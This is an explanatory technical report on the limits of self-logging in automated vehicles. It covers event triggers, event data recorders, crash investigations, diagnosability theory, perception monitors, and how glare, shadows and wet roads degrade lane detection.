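# The Limits of Self-Reporting in Automated Vehicles: Finding and Reconstructing Failures the System Did Not Detect

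## What an automated vehicle records about its own driving

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Most automated vehicles also record their own driving, including speed, steering angle, warnings to the driver and equipment faults. Investigators use these records after a crash to work out what the vehicle did. Manufacturers and regulators use them to count how often something goes wrong.

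These records can miss failures because many entries depend on an event trigger, a rule that writes a log entry or saves a recording when a stated condition holds. The list of such entries is the event log. If the condition is that the software has found a problem, a problem it misses leaves no entry. For example, a car can drift over a lane line hidden by glare while its log shows normal driving. This is an undetected failure, meaning one during which the system's own description of the situation shows nothing wrong.

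### One second on the highway

Most manufacturers keep the details of their software private. An exception is openpilot, a driver assistance system from comma.ai that owners fit to ordinary cars and whose code is public. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise throughout. Suppose a car with openpilot is travelling at 65 mph on a gentle bend, covering about 29 metres each second.

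kvynlim, in *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, puts the road camera's rate at 20 frames a second, which at this speed means a new picture every metre and a half. Each frame goes to a neural network. Its output, according to comma.ai's own *How Does openpilot Work?*, which describes the system as of 2021, is a desired driving path together with lane lines, road edges and the vehicles ahead. This step is perception, the part of the software that turns sensor data into a description of lanes, signals, vehicles and people. A painted line has now become a set of numbers. The steering programs further along work from those numbers and do not go back to the picture.

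A planner then uses the predicted path, and sometimes the lane lines, to compute how sharply the car should turn over the next few seconds. A control program, running 100 times a second, converts that curvature into a steering angle and then into commands specific to the car model. The commands travel over the controller area network (CAN), the shared wiring that carries messages between a car's electronic units. DESOSA's *from vision to architecture* (2020) describes the same steps for a curve in the road, from the camera to the CAN wiring.

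Other programs record all this as it happens. *Logging*, a page of comma.ai's documentation, lists what openpilot saves for each one-minute segment of a trip: every message that its programs sent one another, a video file for each camera, and a thinned-out copy small enough to upload over a slow connection. The second on the bend therefore leaves 20 frames of road video, the network's lane lines, the planned curvature and the steering commands. If the network put a lane line half a metre too far to the left, the recording contains both the wrong position and the video that would reveal it. No entry flags the mismatch, so someone has to compare the two to find it.

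Tesla's Autopilot, also a driver assistance system, has the same broad layout of sensors, processing and actuators with CAN between them. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, describes the system in its report on a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Model S on Autopilot ran under a semitrailer crossing the highway. The data Tesla supplied from that car was much narrower than an openpilot log. It consisted of 53 variables and the text of 42 different error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash.

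### The kinds of record

Raw sensor data are recordings from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) before the software has interpreted them. They are bulky and raise privacy questions, so vehicles that save them often do so only around a trigger. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a review for the UK Department for Transport, describes a specification from the standards body SAE International under which the data logger saves four images a second over the five seconds before a trigger. It also mentions Toyota and General Motors cars, from the 2020 model year, that keep images from the emergency-braking camera before, during and after a crash. Outsiders can get those images only from the manufacturer and only with legal authority. Investigators at Williston recovered pictures from the car's memory card, but they came from an unrelated earlier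 event and, by design, carried no timestamps. In a later Tesla crash, involving a truck of the carrier FirstFleet, the NTSB received video from the forward camera and images from other cameras, so the data that survive can differ a great deal between two cars of the same make.

The interpreted state is the perception system's interpretation of the sensor data, such as where the lanes are, whether there is a car ahead and how far away it is. The Model S at Williston logged the distance to the vehicle ahead and the state of its automated systems, recording some values at a fixed rate and others only when they changed. The memory card normally holds this record for the life of the car. The car also sends the record to Tesla from time to time over a mobile or wireless connection (telematics), and anything newer than the last upload exists only on board. No commercial tool could read the data,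 so the NTSB had to rely on Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret them.

For the last 1 minute 35 seconds before the Williston crash, the record shows no vehicle ahead, although a truck was across the road at the end of that period. The record contains the software's output, which can differ from what was on the road. Values that the car stores only when they change are also hard to interpret, because a long gap between entries can mean that the scene stayed the same or that the software missed a change.

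CAN data are the messages sent between a car's electronic units, and they mostly describe what the car physically did. *Unsupervised Driving Event Discovery Based on Vehicle CAN-data* (2023) recorded 113 signals from a Tesla Model 3 at 200 values a second. It kept nine as relevant to driving events: front brake pressure on each side, motor torque, accelerator position, steering wheel angle, speed, forward and sideways acceleration, and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning about its vertical axis). None of the nine gives the position of a lane line. The messages are lost once sent unless a device copies them. Anyone who can attach a logger can do that, but interpreting the messages requires a key to each model's message codes; comma.ai publishes a library of these keys.

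Event log entries briefly record that a trigger has fired. United Nations rules require cars with automated lane keeping to have a dedicated recorder. According to Chapman, the events it must record include switching the system on and off, requests that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, failures and involvement in a *detected* collision. Chapman expects those data to become available only after an incident. Entries can be selective. The Williston log of a 41-minute trip contains seven visual warnings and six chimes prompting the driver to hold the wheel, but nothing to indicate that the system had identified the truck.

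A fault code is narrower still, since an electronic unit sets one when a check on its own parts or connections fails. At Williston, the collision disrupted the car's systems and triggered fault codes, which helped to fix the time of impact at 4:36:12.7 p.m. but did not show what caused the crash. Workshops read fault codes with diagnostic equipment and can clear them, so how long one lasts depends on the unit and on who has serviced the car. Some manufacturers also share them remotely. Chapman lists fault codes among the data that recent BMWs make available with the driver's consent.

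The event data recorder (EDR) is what most people mean by a car's black box. It usually sits in the module that controls the airbags and keeps a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. Under *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, it saves data only when a crash or other physical occurrence reaches a set threshold, or when a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag, fires. Until then the data sit in a temporary buffer. The original US standard was five seconds of data before the crash, at two readings a second. New rules raise this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, phased in from September 2028. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety estimates that over 99 percent of vehicles already have an EDR. When NHTSA issued the longer recording requirement, it explained that a 2015 privacy law gives access to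 the owner and to others with a legal exception, and that downloading the data leaves the original in the device unchanged.

An EDR provides good evidence about an impact but poor evidence about lane-keeping, because a car that drifts over a line and back hits nothing, so the recorder saves nothing. Even when there is a crash, the recording window can be too short. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane into a gore, the triangle of pavement between a highway and a diverging lane, and struck the crash cushion at the far end. The NTSB used the continuous log on the car's memory card to date the first leftward steering input to about 5.9 seconds before impact, just outside a five-second window. The NTSB also found that most EDRs hold no data on whether driving automation was active.

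The Model S in the Williston crash had no EDR, and no rule required one. Its airbags did not deploy when it went under the trailer, most likely because the car lost so little speed. They deployed about 8.4 seconds later, when it hit a utility pole. An EDR recording of the five seconds before that deployment would have started after the fatal impact.

Any of these records can also be lost. After a fatal Tesla crash in Texas, the NTSB reported that fire had destroyed the onboard storage device and damaged the module that holds the crash data.

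### Who is supposed to notice

How much a missing entry matters depends partly on whose job it was to watch the road. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale of driving automation, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* restates it for the public. At Level 0 the car gives only momentary help, such as a warning or emergency braking. At Level 1 it continuously controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At all three levels the human drives and monitors the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a human must be available to take over when the system can no longer operate. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere.

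In this report, "driver assistance system" means Level 2. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task within set conditions and without human supervision. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can change level several times in a trip. It also reflects the roles the design assigns to the driver and the system, whatever they actually do, so a Level 2 driver who is looking at a phone still has the job of monitoring. NHTSA tells consumers that even the highest level of automation available to them needs their undivided attention.

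Higher levels of automation depend more on the vehicle to detect its own errors. At Level 2, the driver is expected to notice when the car is leaving its lane. The log may show only that the driver steered or braked, without the reason, and may contain no trace of the error if the driver missed it. At Level 3, the driver waits for a request to take over, which the system can make only for a problem it has recognised. At Level 4, nobody on board is responsible for catching perception errors, so the data may contain no driver reaction that hints at one.

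### Faults, perception failures and violations

A component fault, meaning a part that has stopped working, such as a dead camera, is the easiest kind of problem for a vehicle to report because a missing signal is easy to detect. The Model X in the Mountain View crash had been in for service less than three weeks earlier, partly because a navigation fault had stopped the cruise control and triggered the alert "maps not loaded". The service staff could not reproduce the problem. The car's log from the time of the crash shows the cruise control working and no such alert.

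In a perception failure, the camera works but the software misinterprets the image. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot steered the Model X into the gore, without alerting the driver, because of limits in the vision software's ability to keep to the correct lane. The driver, probably distracted by a game on a phone, did not correct the steering. Once in the gore, the system no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate from 61.9 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph. The car had no broken part to report. Its collision warning also gave no alert, which was within specification because Tesla had not designed the system to detect a crash cushion.

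A vehicle can break a traffic law while working perfectly, so investigators need separate evidence to determine whether it broke a law and whether its software misread the scene. Before the Williston crash, the driver had set the cruise control to 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. Autopilot, which would have allowed up to 90 mph on that road, held the set speed as intended. The system also failed to detect the truck, but police cited the truck driver for not yielding.

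In December 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about red-light, wrong-way and lane-use violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a driver assistance system. The agency had 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports under its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. For each incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include faults and "degrades", what the system perceived of the signals, signs and lane markings, and whether that perception was accurate. NHTSA also asked for vehicle logs, EDR reports, videos and recordings of the car's display. Tesla cannot determine whether the system's perception was accurate from its interpreted state alone, because that state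 is what is in doubt. It also needs the video or someone who knows where the lane markings are.

Suppose a driver complains that the car drifted over the centre line on a bend at sunset and came back. There was no collision, so the EDR is blank. There is no fault code, and the trip's event log has no entry for that minute. The records could look like this if the car had kept to its lane, or if the software had put the lane line in the wrong place and steered by it without detecting the error.

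## Why a system cannot log a failure it has not detected

The car on the bend could cross the centre line without leaving a log entry because the event trigger for lane crossings uses only the perception software's estimate of where the lane is. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) describe a similar arrangement in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, an analysis for NHTSA of a generic Level 3 highway system. The decision-making software in that system typically does not use raw sensor data.

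The perception system converts a road scene into an interpreted state, and the trigger either writes a log entry or does not, based only on that state. If two different scenes produce the same interpreted state, the trigger gives the same output for both, even if the car is in its lane in one and over the line in the other. Changing the trigger's threshold does not help, because the values compared against it are the same in both scenes.

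The argument applies only to triggers that use the interpreted state. A trigger for hard braking or sudden steering uses other sensors, and it might fire if the driver notices the drift and pulls the car back.

### A lane crossing in numbers

A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a lane 3.6 m wide, has 0.85 m between each side and the nearest line (half of 3.6 minus half of 1.9). A simple trigger therefore writes a log entry when the car's centre is more than 0.85 m from the centre of the lane.

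Suppose the car's centre is 1.2 m to the right of the lane's centre, so that the car's right side is 0.35 m over the line. If the software places the lane correctly, it computes an offset of 1.2 m and the trigger writes an entry. If the software places the whole lane 0.6 m too far to the right, it computes an offset of 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 m. That offset would put the car's right side 0.25 m inside the line, so the trigger writes nothing. The software would compute the same offset for a car that really was 0.6 m off centre in a correctly placed lane.

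| Situation | True offset | Error in lane position | Computed offset | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the line, lane in the correct place | 1.2 m | 0 | 1.2 m | Yes |
| Over the line, lane misplaced | 1.2 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 m | No |
| Inside the line, lane in the correct place | 0.6 m | 0 | 0.6 m | No |
| Over the line, centred in a misplaced lane | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 0 | No |
| Over the line, no line perceived | 1.2 m | – | None | No |

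To hide a crossing, the error must be at least as large as the car's distance over the line, so 0.35 m would have been enough here. The same misplaced lane can also cause false entries. With the 0.6 m error, a car 0.3 m left of the true centre would have a computed offset of 0.9 m, and the trigger would record a crossing that did not happen.

Automatic steering makes the problem worse. The system steers to bring the computed offset towards zero, which moves the car to the middle of the lane the software has detected. If the detected lane is 1.2 m too far to the right and the car follows it closely, the car ends up 0.35 m over the real line. The log then shows a computed offset of about zero, which looks like unusually good lane-keeping.

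Becker and colleagues include errors of this type among seven ways in which lane-detection software can go wrong. The software may place the lines so that the perceived lane extends into the next one, or mistake skid marks or the remains of old markings for lane lines. It may also be slow to replace a wrong line with the correct one. The trigger then fires late if the car is still over the line when the correction comes, and does not fire if the car has already returned to its lane. The study was purely analytical, with no simulation or road testing, so it does not show how common these errors are.

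When the software detects no line, the trigger has no offset to compare with 0.85 m. What happens next depends on the design. According to Becker and colleagues, one common strategy is to follow the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle drifts over the line, the car behind drifts with it, and an offset measured from the leader's path stays small. Becker and colleagues also suggest that the lane software send a "data not available" signal. A trigger can record that signal, but the entry would show only that the software had stopped detecting the lane, not that the car had left it.

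### Diagnosability

Fault-detection theory has a general version of this argument. Sampath and colleagues introduced diagnosability in 1995 for systems that move through a series of distinct states. An observer cannot see the fault and has to infer it from visible signals. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) states that a fault is not diagnosable if two infinite histories produce the same observations and only one of them contains the fault.

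The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) illustrate the condition with small abstract systems. In a car, the fault could be a lane crossing and the normal signal a computed offset below 0.85 m. In one of the systems, which matches the case of the misplaced lane, the normal signal continues after the fault, so the observer can never infer that anything happened.

Another system produces a visible symptom two steps after the fault, as a car might if it ran onto a rumble strip and its wheels began to shake. The observer can then infer the fault after a short delay. Bollig also describes a system in which a blank replaces the normal signal at the moment of the fault. The observer can diagnose that fault only because nothing else in the system produces a blank. A real car can lose sight of the lane lines for many harmless reasons, so a gap in its lane data would be much weaker evidence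 of a fault.

In a further example, the symptom always appears eventually, but there is no limit on how long it takes. An observer with unlimited time and memory would learn of the fault, but a recorder that keeps only the last few minutes of data might overwrite its record of the crossing before the symptom appeared.

The proof behind these examples concerns diagnosers, which are rules that read the observations and decide whether to raise an alarm. Bollig requires a diagnoser to raise the alarm within a fixed number of steps after every fault, and never to raise it when there has been no fault. Suppose a history with a fault and a history without one produce identical observations until the time limit has passed. The diagnoser would have to raise the alarm in one case and not in the other, which is impossible because it receives the same observations in both. Bollig also proves the converse,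 that a working diagnoser exists if there is no such pair of histories.

Without the ban on false alarms, a manufacturer could save an entry every time the camera faces a low sun. Those entries would include the crossing on the bend, but also every uneventful drive at sunset, and someone would need other evidence to tell the crossing from the uneventful drives.

### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

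A system can misplace a lane even when no part is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such errors. It deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification, or sensors and software that do not perform well enough in some conditions, and it applies to systems at Levels 1 to 5. Errors without a malfunction fall outside ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

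The standard groups driving scenarios by whether the designers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. If designers know that a scenario is unsafe, they can change the system or restrict where it operates. In an unknown unsafe scenario, the system cannot drive safely and the designers have not identified the problem. Manufacturers search for these scenarios through analysis, simulation and test driving. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that manufacturers are unlikely ever to find them all.

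"Unknown" here means unknown to the designers. A failure is undetected if the car's software does not detect it on a particular drive, even if the designers knew about the hazard that caused it. Low sun, for example, is a well-known hazard for cameras, but the software may still not detect that it has the lane in the wrong place.

Both problems arise when a manufacturer monitors cars already on the road. The draft of ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives field monitoring of incidents as an example of a safety measure for this phase. If the monitoring relies on event logs, it will mostly find the kinds of failure that somebody has already written a trigger for, and an unknown scenario is unlikely to have one.

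The draft also defines fallback as the driver taking over or the vehicle moving to a safer condition, such as a stop. Fallback follows a failure, or the *detection* of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour. So if the software does not detect that it has misjudged the lane's position, it might not issue a takeover request or log the error.

### Three reasons for a missing entry

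A log entry can be missing because the software never detected the problem, as with the misplaced lane and the truck at Williston. In such cases the interpreted state is itself wrong, so an investigator who has only that state may be unable to find the failure.

Sometimes the software perceives the situation correctly but no rule classifies it as a failure. A trigger might require the computed offset to stay above 0.85 m for one second, so that momentary errors don't create log entries. A car that spent 0.9 seconds over the line at 65 mph would travel 26 metres without creating an entry. The offsets would still be correct, and anyone who had them could apply a stricter rule afterwards. Gaps in the specification can have the same effect. ISO's draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification does not cover them.

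Correct perception also does not guarantee a good decision. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) separates perception failures from failures of driving policy, the rules a vehicle uses to choose its actions. In one set of experiments, the driving policy's failure rate after timely and correct detection ranged from one in a million to one in 100,000, and it influenced safety more than perception failures did. That result depends on the chosen parameters, which made perception failures rare, but it shows why triggers based only on poor perception would be too narrow. They could record nothing when a car recognises a hazard but responds badly.

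In other cases the software detects a failure, but the log entry is lost or never reaches the manufacturer. Fire may destroy the storage device, as in the Texas crash, or the car may not yet have uploaded its newest data. The driver may still remember a warning, and a second copy of the entry may exist elsewhere in the car or on the manufacturer's servers. A count of uploaded entries alone would miss the event even though the software detected it.

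Better storage would have preserved the entry that the fire destroyed, and a more sensitive trigger would have caught the brief crossing. Neither would help with the misplaced lane, the only example in which the car's own description of its lane position shows nothing wrong.

### Checks that might reveal the error

Cars have more information than a single estimate of lane position. The argument fails if a trigger can read any signal that differs depending on whether the car is in its lane or over the line.

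A confidence score is one such signal. In the system that Becker and colleagues analyse, the algorithms attach a confidence score to their output. If the score stays below a threshold for too long (in their example, below 98 percent for more than one second), the system begins to restrict its functions or hand control back to the driver. Two scenes with the same computed offset could have different confidence scores, and a trigger could record the scene with the low score.

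This works only if the score drops when the software is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, note that a neural network can run without any hardware or programming error and still give a wrong answer for an input unlike its training data. A crisp skid mark might look more like a lane line than worn paint does, and get a higher score. The one-second allowance also means that a short drop in confidence causes no response. Some vehicles also have degradation detection, software meant to detect when the sensors can no longer pick up their surroundings well enough, and to warn the driver or stop the vehicle. Testing is needed to establish how often it succeeds.

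A second sensor is a stronger check because it measures the scene differently. Antonante and colleagues describe a test that compares the obstacles found by a camera with those found by lidar. If the lists differ, the test fails, and a trigger can record the disagreement, though not which sensor was wrong. If both sensors miss the same obstacle, the lists agree and the test may pass. The paper calls this kind of test a "Weak-OR", which catches an error in some of the outputs it compares but may pass when all of them are wrong.

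Their probabilistic model of such tests, which worked well in their experiments, multiplies the chances of missing each failure. If the test has a 10 percent chance of missing each of two failures when it occurs alone, the model gives a 1 percent chance of missing both when they occur together. For two sensors that overlook the same object, the real figure could be close to 100 percent, because the test would find no disagreement between them.

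Cross-checks can still be very useful. Antonante and colleagues recreated several kinds of perception failure in a driving simulator, using Baidu's Apollo driving software. In realistic scenarios, their monitors detected failures early enough to stop the vehicle before an accident, and they typically ran in less than five milliseconds. But those experiments involved obstacles, and a second sensor may help little with lane position. The system in the NHTSA analysis has a camera and radar, yet its lane software takes lane markings only from the camera. Radar could help where there is a guardrail, if the system knows how far the rail is from the lane line.

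A map could give the lane's position without the car detecting lane markings, but the car must also know its own position precisely. Becker and colleagues put the precision of standard commercial GPS at about 2 to 5 m. The lane error in the example is 0.6 m, so a check with a tolerance of 2 m would miss it. A detailed map and centimetre-level positioning could expose the error if the map is up to date.

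Shared inputs can weaken even that check. In the generic system, the software finds the car's position in the lane by comparing GPS with a road model built from the on-board sensors. One suggested safeguard compares the resulting position with the map and the road model, and another uses the road model to verify the map. If the camera software misplaces the lane, the error may carry into both the road model and the position calculated from it, in which case the two would agree although both are wrong. The map helps only if comparing it with the car's position does not depend on the same lane lines.

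Some designs add a separate monitor to check the perception software. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, argues that such monitors are essential because nobody can rely on the output of deep learning models for safety-critical decisions. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a monitor that looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds such an object, it triggers a switch to a deterministic path that does not use AI. That path may avoid mistakes that a neural network learned from its training data, but if it relies on the same camera, it cannot recover a lane line that glare has obscured in the image.

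Shared training can also cause a monitor to miss a failure. Antonante and colleagues note that if two object classifiers learned from similar data and both give the same wrong label, comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. The same problem could arise when one AI system evaluates another. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator for training and testing it, and a Critic that evaluates its performance, all powered by the same underlying model. Waymo presents the shared model as a strength, but it is also a possible common source of error for the Driver and the Critic. This does not prove that the Critic misses the Driver's mistakes. The best test would check whether the Critic detects mistakes that people had found by some other method.

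Bollig makes the same point formally for systems with several observers. Each observer has a different view of the system, and only one of them needs to infer the fault. In one example, each of two observers sees the same signals whether or not the fault has occurred, so neither can diagnose it, and adding more observers like them would not help.

Software can also check whether perception outputs are consistent over time, since lanes and cars do not jump. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) argues that such checks can make more faults diagnosable, and Antonante and colleagues found that they slightly improved their results. At 20 frames a second, a lane that shifted by 0.6 m between frames would imply that the car had moved sideways at 12 metres per second, which software could easily reject. If the same error built up over six seconds, the implied speed would be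 0.1 metres per second, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary drifting within a lane.

### What raw sensor data can still show

The argument concerns the interpreted state and the log, so the raw sensor data may still contain evidence of the failure. As in the openpilot example, stored video may show the real line, and an investigator can then measure how far the car was from it. Engineers can also run newer software on the video and compare the results with the original output.

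Glare is a harder case. If it hid the lane line from the camera, the video may not show where the car was in its lane. The evidence would then have to come from another sensor, from frames before or after the glare, or from outside the car.

The evidence a failure leaves also depends on what causes the vehicle to save recordings. openpilot saves camera video throughout a trip, whether or not its software has found a problem. *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes a monitor that starts recording when it detects an anomaly and saves the related sensor data and perception results for retraining. This is an efficient way to collect difficult cases that the monitor recognises, but if a vehicle had no other rule for saving sensor data, a failure that the monitor missed would leave neither a log entry nor a recording.

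## How glare, dust and missing markings mislead lane detection

Lane detection turns a grid of pixel brightnesses into a few curves that describe the lane, or into a path for the car to follow. Older programs detected edges, where brightness changes sharply, and fitted lines through them. Current systems mostly use neural networks, which learn from images with labelled lanes.

*Breaking Down Monocular Ambiguity* (2025) sorts lane detection networks into four types. Segmentation networks label each pixel as lane line or background, and a later step joins the labelled pixels into lines. Anchor-based networks start from preset lines and predict how far each has to shift to match the paint. In a common variant, the network picks the most likely position of the line in each row of the image. Keypoint networks find separate points along a line and group them. Curve-based networks predict the coefficients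 of an equation such as x = a + by + cy², where y is the distance ahead and x is the line's sideways position. *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) notes that curve-based methods are sensitive to small changes in the coefficients. In the equation above, an error of 0.001 in c moves the line by 0.1 m at 10 m ahead and 0.9 m at 30 m.

A lane detector must convert a line in the image into a position on the road, and *GLane3D* (2025) points to a notable gap between the two. Some newer networks therefore predict lines directly in three dimensions. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists others that use several cameras, sometimes with lidar, to build a small map of the lanes during the drive. Some systems, such as openpilot, predict the driving path directly. That path can continue where the paint stops, but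 it can also be wrong even when the detected lines are correct.

### When the line disappears

When a line is missing, a system can extrapolate it. *Flexible 3D Lane Detection by Hierarchical Shape Matching* (2024) describes a row-based network that handles places with no visual clue by drawing on a wider area of the image. This helps when a truck hides part of a line, but the output for that part is a guess that can look just like a measurement. A system can also follow the vehicle ahead or take the lane from a map, both of which have the weaknesses already described. Another option is to steer by the edge of the pavement, but the pavement may widen at a lay-by.

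*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied lane keeping assist, which steers to keep a car in its lane, in ordinary cars. It used over 200 hours of driving in Florida and over 80 hours from volunteers in other regions. Where a line ended at a ramp or merge, some cars still located it correctly, some lost it and some detected a different line. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 m to the left at a merge, and its lane keeping then disengaged. A Ford Mach-E stayed centred where the road divided, possibly because its software steered by the line that had not changed.

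These outcomes leave different traces in the record. When the software loses a lane line, the record can show a gap or a low confidence score. When it detects a line late, the record can show a gap followed by a sudden shift. When it steadily follows a wrong line, as with the misplaced lane, the record may show none of these signs.

According to *GFSR* (2026), many lane detectors learn their confidence score mainly from whether a line exists, not from whether its position is right, which is one reason a skid mark can score higher than worn paint. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that object detectors give no explicit measure of uncertainty for areas where they predict nothing. Work on making scores accurate also tends to ignore false negatives, where a detector misses an object that is there. openpilot gives each lane line a probability, so a lost line can at least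 show up as a low number.

### Contrast and retroreflectivity

A camera can detect paint only if it differs from the road. Michelson contrast measures the difference in brightness as (Lm − Lb) / (Lm + Lb), where Lm is the brightness of the marking and Lb is the brightness of the road. Paint three times as bright as the road has a contrast of 0.5, and paint as bright as the road has a contrast of 0. Some studies instead use Weber contrast, (Lm − Lb) / Lb, which gives 2 for the brighter paint, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles*, a study for road agencies in Australia and New Zealand, found that contrast was critical for lane detection and that line width, lane width and continuity also mattered.

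At night, most of the light on an unlit road comes from the car's own headlights. Glass beads in lane markings send some of this light back towards the car. Retroreflectivity measures how much, in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lx). According to the US highway research programme NCHRP, new markings often reach 250 or more, and the value falls with traffic and snow clearance. The US manual on traffic control devices now includes requirements for maintaining minimum levels. MassDOT (2025), the Massachusetts transport department, warns that the usual visual inspections can give subjective results.

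### Low sun

A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. Many sensors made for cars reach about a million to 1, but Wang and colleagues still list overexposed lane lines in direct sun among the common problems for lane detection. A pixel saturates when it reaches its maximum value, and if both the line and the road around it saturate, there is no contrast between them.

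A shorter exposure prevents some of the saturation but darkens everything else. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026) shows this trade-off with a cabin camera that measures a driver's pulse. At sunset, a 20-millisecond exposure saturated most of the face, while a short one left the forehead, shaded by the sun visor, too dark. Combining two exposures solved the problem. In outdoor tests, *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025) found that a method with shorter exposures coped better with sun glare but gave darker images. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, notes that methods for removing reflections after capture fail when extreme light has wiped out the image content.

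Sunlight can also hide a line without saturating any pixels, because light scattered in the lens or windshield adds brightness to both the line and the road. Suppose the line has a brightness of 3 and the road 1. Their contrast, the difference divided by the sum, is 0.5. If scattering adds 10 to both, the values become 13 and 11, and the contrast falls to 2/24, or about 0.08.

Glare depends partly on the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. A level camera with a 12 mm lens and a sensor 7.1 mm high covers about 16 degrees above the horizon. If the car is heading towards the sun, the sun is in the picture whenever its elevation is below 16 degrees. The sun rises or sinks by at most 15 degrees an hour, so it stays that low for at least an hour after sunrise and before sunset. Above 16 degrees, its light can still strike the lens and scatter.

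Low sun also casts long shadows, whose edges can resemble painted lines. At an elevation of 10 degrees, a guard rail 0.75 m high casts a shadow about 4.3 m long, which is more than the width of a typical lane. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test seven lane detectors. They trained the detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on 50,292 images with and without shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic that hid the lines.

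Accuracy, the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the true position, fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points. Shadows reduced it most, by 7.2 points. A stricter measure, the F1 score, counts a lane as found only if more than 85 percent of its points are correct, and penalises both missed and false lanes. F1 fell by 10.5 points on average, and by 33.9 points at the highest of five severity levels. Reflections lowered F1 slightly more than shadows did (13.4 points against 12.8, averaged over the seven detectors).

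Points counted as correct in this test could still be far enough off to hide a lane crossing. With the simulated camera, an error of 20 pixels corresponds to about 0.3 m at a distance of 10 m and 0.9 m at 30 m. The test did not measure confidence, and its images differ from real ones. One detector trained on real roads had F1 scores of 77 to 97 percent on real images but only 48 to 58 percent on the simulated set.

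Direct glare is therefore most likely to make the software miss a line, while shadows can make it detect a false one. But *OpenLKA* (2025), which introduced the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, reports that in real driving, strong reflections from the pavement and markings can also cause inaccurate detections and erratic steering. A missing line may leave a gap in the record, but there may be no gap if the software mistakes a shadow for a line.

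### Wet roads

Water covers the glass beads in lane markings, so the markings reflect less headlight back toward the vehicle. It also makes the road surface more like a mirror, so lamps and signs produce bright streaks on the road.

An earlier track test by Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), reported in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, measured how rain affects the contrast and detection of lane markings. In simulated rain of 35 mm an hour by day, the Michelson contrast of flat lines was 0.06, compared with 0.25 on the dry stretch before it. The probability that open-source driver assistance software detected them fell from 0.88 to 0.71. Structured lines, whose raised texture lets water drain, also lost contrast, from 0.19 to 0.09, but their detection probability rose from 0.76 to 0.81. Certad and colleagues could not find a single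 minimum contrast for reliable detection. They recommend renewing markings when retroreflectivity falls below 150 mcd/m²/lx in dry conditions or 35 in wet ones. The paper also calls for structured markings to be mandatory, and two of its four authors worked for a road-marking supplier, which is a possible conflict of interest.

On the wet surface at dusk, a bright lamp shining at the car reduced detection further, to 0.53 for flat lines and 0.39 for structured ones. On a dry road the same lamp hardly changed the contrast of flat lines, but detection still fell from 0.91 to 0.81. The effect depended heavily on the lamp's position, so Certad and colleagues call their glare results inconclusive.

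In *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why wet lines are hard to detect. They drove over nine 100-metre sections of a German motorway by day and night, with a camera and a lidar, and analysed markings 10 to 30 m ahead. Their edge score divides one brightness-change threshold, low enough to keep 80 percent of the edge pixels on the markings, by another, high enough to reject 99 percent of the edge pixels elsewhere on the road. A score below 1 means that no single threshold can do both.

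| White lines and conditions | Camera contrast (Weber) | Edge score | Lidar contrast (Weber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, dry day | 0.67 | 6.03 | 3.33 |
| Flat, dry night | 4.98 | 22.47 | 3.19 |
| Flat, wet night | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Structured, dry day | 0.63 | 7.63 | 2.09 |
| Structured, dry night | 4.87 | 23.96 | 2.00 |
| Structured, wet night | 3.98 | 5.03 | 0.79 |

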